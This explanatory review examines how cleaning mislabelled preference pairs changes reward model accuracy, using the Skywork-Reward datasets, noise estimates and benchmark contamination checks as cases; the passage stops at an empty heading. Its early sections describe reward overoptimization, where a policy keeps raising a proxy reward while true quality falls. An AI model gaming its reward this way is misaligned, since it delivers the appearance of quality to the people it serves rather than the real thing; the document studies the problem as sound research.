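# Measured effects of preference-data cleaning on reward model accuracy and downstream reinforcement learning

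## Preference data, label noise and reward overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models toward behaviour that people can recognise but find hard to specify. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a model that predicts which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model until that model scores its answers highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is now one part of a longer process called post-training.

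Many comparisons in preference data have wrong or arbitrary labels. A second problem is that when developers optimise a language model hard enough against predicted preferences, it eventually gets worse as judged by people's actual preferences. Correcting the labels could plausibly reduce this second problem, but that depends on several steps, and people often mistake evidence for an early step for evidence for a later one.

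### From comparisons to a policy

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human annotators supply the label in some data sets, a language model in others. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores *a* and the rejected answer scores *b*, the predicted probability of the recorded label is σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises, over all pairs,

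loss = −log σ(a − b)

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the model gives the label a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had swapped the labels by mistake, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability, so it is 0.82 with the wrong label and 0.18 with the right one. In this example, mislabelling a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore makes its gradient about four and a half times as large. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, so a pair can teach the model which answer is better but not whether either is good.

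The language model being optimised is called the policy. The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights in deliberately small steps, raising the probability of answers that score above expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works similarly but uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the expectation. Both usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL distance, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. They do this partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*.

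Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, using the starting model as the reference.

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained to raise, and the gold reward is the score from a separate, more trusted judge that stands in for true quality. Both tend to rise early in optimization. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

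### Kinds of bad label

Strictly, label noise means labels that contradict the preference they are meant to record. Random flips are the easiest kind to simulate. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reverse each correct label with a fixed probability. If annotators prefer an answer with probability p and flips occur at rate e, the recorded preference has probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). With p at 0.8 and a quarter of labels flipped, this is 0.65, still above one half. Given enough data, the reward model should still rank the answers correctly, but with a smaller gap between their scores.

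Labeling errors are probably not spread evenly across pairs. Gao and colleagues also simulate an annotator who makes more mistakes when the two answers are closer in quality, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same method as a more realistic model of disagreement. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give every pair its own flip probability, which they estimate from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the gap in reward. Unlike random flips, this instance-dependent noise can make errors outnumber correct labels on some types of prompt. The reward model then learns the reversed order for those prompts, and more data of the same type reinforces the mistake. One plausible cause is verbosity bias, listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which makes longer answers look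 more helpful than they are.

Other pairs are hard to label because the two answers are about equally good, not because anyone made a mistake. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap between their scores across ten reward models was 0.0027. Pairs like this are common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human annotators ranking 500 pairs called 30.9% of them equal. If the labelling form has no "equal" option, annotators have to choose arbitrarily, and their choice looks the same in the data as a firm preference.

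In another group of comparisons, both answers are bad. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found an example in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both answers go along with the plan. Whichever answer the annotator picks, the Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to rank it above the other, even though both deserve a low score.

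Yeh and colleagues had three experienced members of their laboratory relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs, adding "both are good" and "both are bad" as options. The annotators labelled a quarter of the pairs "rejected is better" and another quarter "both are bad". These shares do not apply to the whole data set, because the sample took equal numbers from four groups of very unequal size, and the group with the most suspicious labels makes up only 7% of the data. Where a committee of eight reward models and the new annotators all disagreed with the original label, mislabelling explained 64% of cases. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, it explained 2%. Most of the remaining disagreement among annotators came from different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmful, different criteria, and questions whose answers depend on taste.

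### How much noise public data sets contain

The most recent set of estimates comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

| Data set | Who labelled it | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
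| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Each percentage is the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source library that finds labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Pan and colleagues give little detail on how they applied it, but the format of the data may help explain the spread from 1% to 48%. Their method scores single answers rather than pairs. The 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs usually counted in that set, which suggests that each answer was entered separately and labelled good or bad according to whether it won. That would inflate the estimate, because a decent answer that lost to a better one looks mislabelled when it is scored alone. The three sets with low rates avoid this problem because they include a rating for each answer. The two high figures are better read as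 rough upper estimates than as error rates.

Other methods give lower numbers for HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the set and found that about 25% of its pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label. Yeh and colleagues used eight outside reward models and found that at least five preferred the rejected answer on 25.8% of pairs (21% in the helpfulness part and 39% in the harmlessness part). Despite the similar totals, the two methods may not have flagged the same pairs.

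An older figure, that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, comes from Gao and colleagues, who took it from published rates of disagreement between judges. Disagreement rates can exceed error rates. Two annotators who each err independently on 15% of pairs will disagree on about 25%, and annotators can disagree on ambiguous pairs without either being wrong.

A 6% flag rate does not mean that 94% of the labels match what people prefer. Cleanlab tests whether labels fit a pattern, so a language model's consistent labels will pass even where people would choose otherwise. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports a human check on 400 pairs from four sources, with ties allowed and chance agreement at 33%. GPT-4, which labelled that data set, agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three 68.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another about as often as GPT-4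 agreed with them, so much of the disagreement may be due to ambiguity.

### Finding suspect pairs and treating them

A cleaning method combines a detector that picks out suspect pairs with an operation that deals with them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 such methods and sorts their detectors into three families.

One family of cleaning methods uses a language model as judge. In one version, GPT-4o scores both answers, shown in random order, and a pair is suspect if the rejected answer scores higher. Another family uses reward models. Developers can train several on the data set and flag the pairs with the smallest average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, or use a committee of public reward models and flag pairs where a majority, or all, score the rejected answer higher. The last family uses heuristics, such as the number of topic tags assigned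 to a prompt or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

Reward-model gaps seem to track whether preference labels are correct. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, it agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps and on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with gaps near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. However, reward models trained on a noisy set learn its systematic errors and so cannot flag them, while an outside committee introduces its own preferences. Yeh and Li chose their committee from the top of the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test first released in 2024 that covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. If a reward model trained on data cleaned by such a committee did better on RewardBench, some of the gain could come from learning the committee's preferences.

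Removing a pair is the cautious choice, but it shrinks the data set. Flipping keeps the pair and reverses its label, which corrects a plain mistake. If the pair is ambiguous, though, the new label is as arbitrary as the old one, and if both answers are bad, flipping fixes nothing. Down-weighting keeps the pair but reduces its influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues argue for treating pairs unequally because standard DPO treats a pair that split the annotators the same as one on which they all agreed.

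The loss proposed by Xu and colleagues down-weights suspect pairs by replacing the predicted probability p of the recorded label with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the estimated chance that the label is flipped. In the earlier example, the mislabelled pair's gradient had a magnitude of 0.82. Setting ε to 0.2 reduces that to 0.29. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 its gradient reverses direction, as it would if the label were flipped. The method therefore depends on estimating ε accurately.

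Curation is broader than cleaning because it includes choosing sources, selecting prompts and answers, and balancing topics, as well as fixing labels. The two are easy to confuse. Two of the 13 methods in Yeh and Li keep 6,000 prompts for their complexity or variety and never examine a label. They count as cleaning because the benchmark's definition of bad data includes weak prompts and weak answers. A curated collection such as Skywork-Reward may differ from its rivals in sources, size and label quality at once, so a better score cannot show which difference caused the improvement. To attribute a gain to cleaning, an experiment has to train on the same data set before and after cleaning. If the cleaning removes pairs, the experiment also needs a control that removes the same number at random.

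### What counts as an improvement

The easiest result to obtain is higher held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen preference pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. RewardBench measures this accuracy. Test labels can also be wrong. If a fraction e of them are flipped at random, the measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a true rise from 85% to 90% appears as a rise from 67.5% to 70%. Cleaning the test set along with the training set would therefore raise the measured accuracy even if the reward model had not changed.

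Some studies train one policy with the cleaned data and another with the original, stop both at a fixed point, and have a judge compare their answers. This can show that cleaning produced a better policy at that point, but not whether it reduces overoptimization. Pan and colleagues stop their GRPO runs after 20 steps, with the stated aim of preventing overoptimization. That is sensible if the goal is a good policy, but it doesn't show what would happen with more training. Yeh and Li also judge finished policies, and they mainly use DPO, which has no separate reward model whose score could diverge from true quality.

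Later or milder overoptimization is the hardest of the three to show. Overoptimization is later if gold reward peaks after more optimization, and milder if gold reward falls less after the peak. Showing either requires measuring gold reward at many points as KL distance grows, or as n increases in best-of-n sampling. One point is not enough, because a policy with higher gold reward there may be on a curve that is higher throughout but peaks after the same amount of optimization.

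Cleaning preference data may help because a policy under optimisation drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates, and Pan and colleagues hold that this amplifies errors learned from bad labels. But cleaning may do little about distribution shift, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists alongside label noise and ambiguity. After reinforcement learning, the policy may write answers unlike any in the preference data, and correcting labels on old answers adds no information about new kinds of answer. Experiments are needed to show which source of error matters more. A fair test would train one policy with the cleaned data and one with the original data, start both from the same model, and use a gold judge that had no part in the cleaning.

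## What curated preference sets gained on reward model benchmarks

In October 2024, the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench had been trained on only about 80,000 preference pairs, while other developers were combining several hundred thousand or more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI assembled the pairs from public sources and concluded in *Skywork-Reward* that a small, high-quality set works better than a large one. Their idea of quality covers several things, and correct labels are only a small part of it.

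### From 378,000 pairs to 80,000

The team began with seven sources, which together held about 378,000 pairs. The final set has 81,973.

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Who picked the better answer | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People and language models | People | 7,221 |
| OffsetBias | Language models | GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| WildGuardMix | Language models | People | 6,709 |
| Magpie Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM | 27,785 |
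| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM | 29,682 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM | 2,030 |
| Magpie Air | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 42 |

The four Magpie sets are synthetic. Their makers gave a language model the opening of an empty chat, and the model wrote a user's question and then answered it. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. Magpie pairs made up about 93% of the original pool. The team cut them from roughly 344,000 to 59,539, which accounts for nearly all of the pool's reduction.

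Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two answers, then kept the top 30% in each of maths and coding and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often rated answers from a model with 8 billion parameters above answers from models with 70 billion, which the team attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. Before ranking, they therefore subtracted 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the older Magpie Pro set. They chose these offsets by hand so that data from stronger models would rank higher.

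Ranking pairs by their average score doesn't check the labels, because the average is high whenever both answers are good, whichever one is labeled "chosen". For example, a pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.16 ranks above a pair with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, because their averages are 0.17 and 0.15. Yet the gap between the two answers is much larger in the second pair. ArmoRM's scores also can't reveal its own labeling mistakes here, because it assigned the labels and so the chosen answer always has the higher score.

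The treatment of the human-labelled sources comes closer to cleaning. The team took only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer as more helpful, which excludes ties. They also built pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety set of prompts with refusals and compliant answers, by preferring the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer if it was harmless. An early version of their reward model already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped those as uninformative and used adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt general accuracy on an internal validation set more than it helped safety. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier reward model had ranked correctly.

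That last filter removes pairs whose label contradicts a model's ranking, as do the reward-model detectors in Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods. But it was meant to protect general accuracy, and it removes difficult pairs with correct labels as readily as mislabeled ones. It also affected only 8% of the final set.

### Splitting the RewardBench gain

Liu and colleagues trained 8B and 27B reward models, built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 respectively. For comparison, they also trained both on another team's mixture of about 700,000 pairs and on their own pool before selection. The last three rows of the table come from later rounds of work on the same set.

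| Training data | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Other team's mixture, 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork pool before selection, 378K | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork set, 80K | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork set after removing overlap with the test, 77K | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| Further filtered subset, 66K | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Further filtered subset plus 20K recovered pairs | 95.5 | 96.8 |

The 8B model scored 5.6 points higher with the 80K set than with the 700K mixture. Changing the sources accounts for 4.9 of those points and selecting pairs for 0.7. For the 27B model, changing the sources accounts for 4.5 points and selecting pairs for 1.2.

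Better labels may explain part of the gain from new sources. The 700K mixture includes HH-RLHF and SHP, the two sets with by far the highest noise estimates in Pan and colleagues' comparison. But the new sources also brought different prompts, different topics and answers from stronger models. The scores by category suggest that topic and style mattered a lot. On Chat Hard, where the rejected answers are designed to mislead, the 8B model rose from 67.3 to 84.5, which alone adds 4.3 points to the four-category average. OffsetBias consists of such pairs, with rejected answers that read well but contain specific errors, and the OffsetBias team's own reward model scored 81.8 on Chat Hard. Adding training pairs that resemble the test could therefore produce most of the jump without any label corrections.

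The smaller gain from selection also comes from the chat categories. The 8B model improved by 1.2 points on Chat and 2.8 on Chat Hard, and lost 0.9 on Safety and 0.3 on Reasoning. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, lists 358 test pairs in Chat and 456 in Chat Hard. The improvement therefore amounts to about 17 more pairs judged correctly, from what appears to be a single training run. The 27B model's gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the effect of changing the loss function. On the same 80K pairs, training with the Bradley-Terry loss gave a score of 93.8, and six of the seven alternatives gave scores between 92.3 and 93.7.

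Liu and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size, so their results can't show that the ArmoRM ranking helped. Selection also reduced the share of Magpie pairs from 93% to 73%, which gave the other sources more weight. A random draw of 80,000 pairs would show whether reducing the set's size helps on its own. A second random draw, matched to the final proportions of each source, would show whether the ranking helps beyond the rebalancing.

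The amount of training also differed. The team said they trained on the 378K pool for two epochs (full passes over the data) to match the number of gradient updates in the other runs. But with batches of 128, two epochs make about 5,900 updates on the 378K pool and only about 1,280 on the 81,973 pairs in the 80K set. One epoch on the 700K mixture would make about 5,500, so the counts may roughly match for that comparison. The 80K models thus scored higher after less than a quarter of the updates. Better pairs could explain this, but so could overfitting in the longer run.

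### Overlap with the test

Soon after the release, Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts shared runs of seven or more words with prompts in the Skywork set. About four fifths of the 673 were in maths and coding. He traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a source whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had generated. He suspected that Meta had trained the model on some of the same prompts, which it then reproduced. If so, test prompts can enter a training set without anyone copying them.

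The Skywork team removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, 4,957 according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and released the rest as version 0.2. That paper calls the resulting score decontaminated, which is not quite right because 445 training prompts from other sources still matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining overlap probably harmless, and the scores barely changed when they removed it too. Overlap also doesn't explain their lead over the 700K mixture well, since that mixture matched even more RewardBench prompts, 800 in all.

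Removing test prompts from the training data raised the 8B model's overall score by 0.6 points and the 27B model's by 0.5, although such removal normally lowers scores. The 8B model lost 1.1 points on Chat and gained 2.1 on Safety, while the 27B model lost 1.5 on Chat Hard and gained 2.0 on Reasoning. The team guessed that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, but did not test this.

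A defect in Magpie Ultra suggests another explanation. *RM-R1* reports that in every pair from this source, the rejected answer contains a formatting marker that starts a chat turn, and the chosen answer never does. The chosen answers are also mostly single-turn and the rejected ones multi-turn. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes the same flaw. A reward model can rank all these pairs correctly by detecting the marker, while learning little about which answer is better. The affected pairs make up about 30% of version 0.2. Neither the ArmoRM ranking nor a search for wrong labels would catch the defect, because the labels may well be right. Removing 4,957 Magpie Ultra pairs cut the source by 18%, which alone may have helped.

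A later test by the same team is consistent with this reading. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference sets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on Magpie Ultra, which had supplied a third of the original 80K set, averaged 55.5, the second-lowest result of the 39. Models trained on the three other Magpie sets averaged between 66.2 and 67.0.

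### The 66,000-pair subset

The 2024 paper also describes a further round of filtering, in which the team inspected pairs by hand and had several language models check them. This was closer to cleaning than the original selection was, and it had a larger effect. Training on the remaining 66,000 pairs raised the 8B model to 94.9 and the 27B model to 96.3, about 2.4 points above the scores with the original 80K set and nearly 2 points above those with version 0.2. The team then added back 20,000 selected Magpie pairs that it had discarded earlier, which raised scores by another half point, so the first selection had removed useful data.

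This result is hard to build on because Liu and colleagues do not describe their selection criteria, include no control with random removal, and did not release the models. They wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or a reward signal more useful in RLHF. Overfitting can happen even when the training and test data share no prompts, because a team that tries several selections and keeps the one with the best test score gradually fits its data to the test.

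Later measurements give some support to that doubt, at least for the 80K set. In the 2025 paper, a reward model trained on the 700K mixture scores 85.6 on RewardBench, and the 8B Skywork model trained on version 0.2 scores 93.1. On six other benchmarks, the 700K model averages 65.9 and the Skywork model 65.1. The Skywork model is well ahead on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original, but behind on the other five. Its RM-Bench score looks suspiciously low, but the earlier version of the model averages 66.4, which is still close to the 700K model's average. The six or seven points that curation seemed to add were mostly limited to RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

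### How Skywork-Reward-V2 checks labels

For the second generation, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. This time the team examined the labels, in two stages.

The first stage started from version 0.2 of the older set. For each pair in the pool, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge it. Human annotators then verified some of the labels under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models, but they made the final decision themselves.

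From there the process ran in a loop of eight iterations:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs.
2. For each human-verified pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly. If it gave the correct label a probability *p* of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, so a *p* of 0.6 brought in four new pairs and a *p* of 0.9 only one.
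3. Several language models judged the new pairs. Their prompt included similar pairs with human labels as examples, and the team combined repeated judgements from each model and then the verdicts of the different models.

This stage covered just under a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

The second stage applied the results to the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. A pair could stay as it was if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models judged it again. The team also trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone. About 5 million pairs passed because both this model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with their labels. Roughly 14 million of the original 40 million pairs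 went into a discard pool.

### What happened when the labels changed

The most informative experiment tracks the first stage, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. After each iteration, the team trained three reward models on the pairs gathered so far: one on all the pairs with their original labels, one on only the pairs whose labels had passed the check, and one on those plus the failed pairs with chosen and rejected swapped. The team then repeated the filtering and swapping with language models and the current best reward model, but without human-labelled examples. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks.

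| Pairs gathered up to | Original labels | Failed pairs removed | Failed pairs flipped | Removed, no human guidance | Flipped, no human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Iteration 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Iteration 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Iteration 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By iteration 8, removing the failed pairs had added 6.8 points, and flipping them had added another 4.0. The models with original and flipped labels were trained on largely the same pairs, though not exactly the same, because annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The 10.8-point gap between these models is therefore the closest thing to a before-and-after test of cleaning in either Skywork paper. There is again no control with random removal, but the first column partly makes up for that. It shows that eight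 iterations of extra data with the original labels raised the score by only about two points, so the number of pairs can't have mattered much. In the second stage, adding 12 million more uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over its seed version.

The first row shows the same treatment applied to the older Skywork set, which served as the seed. Removing the pairs that failed the check raised the average by one point, and flipping their labels raised it by three, so even a set its makers had presented as high quality contained labels worth correcting.

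Flipping the rejected pairs helped only with human guidance. When language models and a reward model were used without it, flipping lowered the score in seven of the nine rounds and never raised it by more than 0.3. This would be expected if many of the flips were wrong, because flipping a correct pair adds an error to the data, while removing it only loses an example. Liu and colleagues put the benefit of human guidance at eight or nine points, which is right for the flipped sets, but the benefit for removal alone is 4.8 points.

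The team also tested parts of the process separately in the first iteration. When language models filtered new pairs without human examples, the score rose by 0.1 points, which the team considered possible noise. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with not showing them.

"Human curation" turns out to be too broad a name for what helped. In another experiment the same annotators worked under three protocols, and the team trained a reward model on each result:

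| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation (seed model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The above plus the generated description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The above plus search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

The team gave annotators a different subset under each protocol so that they wouldn't remember pairs. Before curation, reward models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. Plain human relabelling gained only 0.4 points, which may reflect differences between the subsets. The full protocol clearly helped, but it relied on search, code execution and frontier language models as well as human judgement.

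The methods rank in a similar order by agreement with the human-verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of those labels, people without language models 81%, and language models with retrieved human examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. Because the reference labels came from the full protocol, this comparison favours methods that resemble it.

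### Checks on the automatic stage

Humans did not review most of the 26 million pairs, so their quality depends on the second-stage filter. To test the filter, Liu and colleagues sampled pairs that it had kept or flipped and asked people whether they agreed with the result.

| Reward models used as filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork 8B | 69% | 57% |
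| Older Skywork 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

When an older model was used as the filter, people disagreed with around four in ten of the labels it flipped. Combining two older models brought no improvement over the better one, probably because both had learned from the same data and shared its errors. This matters for any cleaning method that uses a committee of public reward models, because adding models offers little protection when they are closely related, as they often are. By the team's count, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

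Even with the best filter, people disputed the labels of 14% of the kept pairs, though some of those disputes are surely matters of taste. The team's final 8B model, trained on the 26 million pairs, averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks. An experimental version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped averages 88.6. The team calls its evidence for flipping "purely empirical" and says its budget did not allow a thorough check of the flipped pairs, which may still contain noisy labels.

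### Two generations compared

Three of the models below use the same 8B Llama 3.1 backbone. The first column gives the 700K mixture for reference. PPE has one part based on human votes and one based on problems with known answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and JudgeBench covers difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Benchmark | 700K mixture | Skywork 80K, first version | Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 26M |
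|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.6 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 64.0 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 63.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.1 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 72.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| Average | 68.7 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 85.8 |

The average score rose by 16.7 points from version 0.2 to the second generation. Unlike the first round of curation, the second produced large gains on every benchmark except RewardBench, where there was little room left to improve. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) still listed the model trained on 26 million pairs as the leader on RewardBench 2.

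The largest gain, 28 points on RM-Bench, is probably overstated. RM-Bench tests whether style affects a reward model's judgments. The correct answer has the better style in the easy condition, the styles match in the normal condition, and the wrong answer is more polished in the hard condition. The version 0.2 model scores 70.5 on easy, 74.2 on normal and 49.3 on hard. Scoring lower on easy than on normal is odd, since the correct answer has the better style on easy, and the first version scored 89.0 on easy in the results that *RM-R1* reproduces. With a similar easy score, version 0.2 would average about 71 rather than 64.7.

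An independent result supports this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B model on the unmodified version 0.2 data and measured 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4 on the three conditions, an average of 66.9. Liu and colleagues trained the same backbone on their new data and report 86.1. This gain of 19 points is more believable than 28, though two different teams trained the models. The 42.4 on the third condition is below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so a reward model trained on the older pairs tends to prefer the polished wrong answer.

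The second generation also has over 300 times as many pairs, so its progress can't be credited to cleaner labels alone. The experiment with original and flipped labels suggests that adding pairs achieves little without correct labels. Similarly, combining all 39 public sets gave an average of 68.9, below the 69.4 of the best single set. Adding pairs did help once the labels had been checked, but relatively few were enough for much of the gain. A preliminary 8B model overtook the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million.

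The backbone also affects scores. With the same data, Qwen3 8B averages 79.3, Gemma 2 9B 82.8 and Llama 3.1 8B 85.8. The team reports a direct comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where their data gives 74.0 and another team's reward model scores 65.8. A second comparison, on 7B Qwen models, is less direct because the two backbones are from different generations. Scores for the same public model also vary by up to two points between tables in the paper, so small differences in these averages mean little.

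Part of the improvement may come from the reward model learning the judgement of the language models that annotated its data. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models they had used for annotation into one judge, which averaged 86.0 on the same benchmarks, almost exactly the score of the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. They also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. When they inspected the benchmarks, they found that those pairs also tend to have a clear winner. Removing ambiguous pairs therefore makes the training set more like the benchmarks, whether or not it better reflects what people want.

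### Doubts about the second generation's scores

After the episode in 2024, the team checked more carefully for test overlap. They removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and used a language model to separate real matches from common phrases. They report finding no further contamination in this second check, but word matching is known to miss paraphrased questions.

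In a July 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, reward model researcher Zhilin Wang objected that the team had not released the data and that such large gains on every benchmark at once were hard to believe. He also objected that the paper did not test the models in RLHF. A later version includes such a test.

Wang tested indirectly for overfitting. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. This instruction doesn't affect which answer is correct, so he deleted it and the repeated letters, then scored the 154 pairs again.

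| Reward model | Original | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with flipped pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork 8B, first version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model lost 21 of the 154 pairs and fell behind the ordinary version, which lost 7. It seems to have learned the benchmark's format from something in the added flipped pairs. Wang treats this as a possible sign of contamination, not proof, which seems right for a single test on so few pairs. Still, the result casts doubt on the additional 2.8 points from the discard pool. The 26-million-pair model dropped no more than the first generation did, and it still scored 16 points above version 0.2 after the change.

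RewardBench 2 offers another check because it came out only in June 2025. According to its abstract, published under the title *RewardEval*, it uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing tests, so older public data are less likely to contain them. The gain there is 12.3 points, smaller than on the five other newer benchmarks but still substantial. Liu and colleagues also report 81.2% agreement with human judgements on a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. That set can't have leaked from a public benchmark, but its labels come from the team that defined what a correct label was.

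## How label noise and filtering change reward model accuracy in controlled tests

Correcting labels in the Skywork pool raised benchmark scores by more than ten points, which suggests that wrong labels would lower them by about as much. Researchers can test this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, training a reward model on the damaged data, and comparing it with one trained on the original. The results seem to conflict, since accuracy barely changes in some tests until a third of the labels are wrong but drops by 14 points in others when a fifth are wrong.

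### How far accuracy falls

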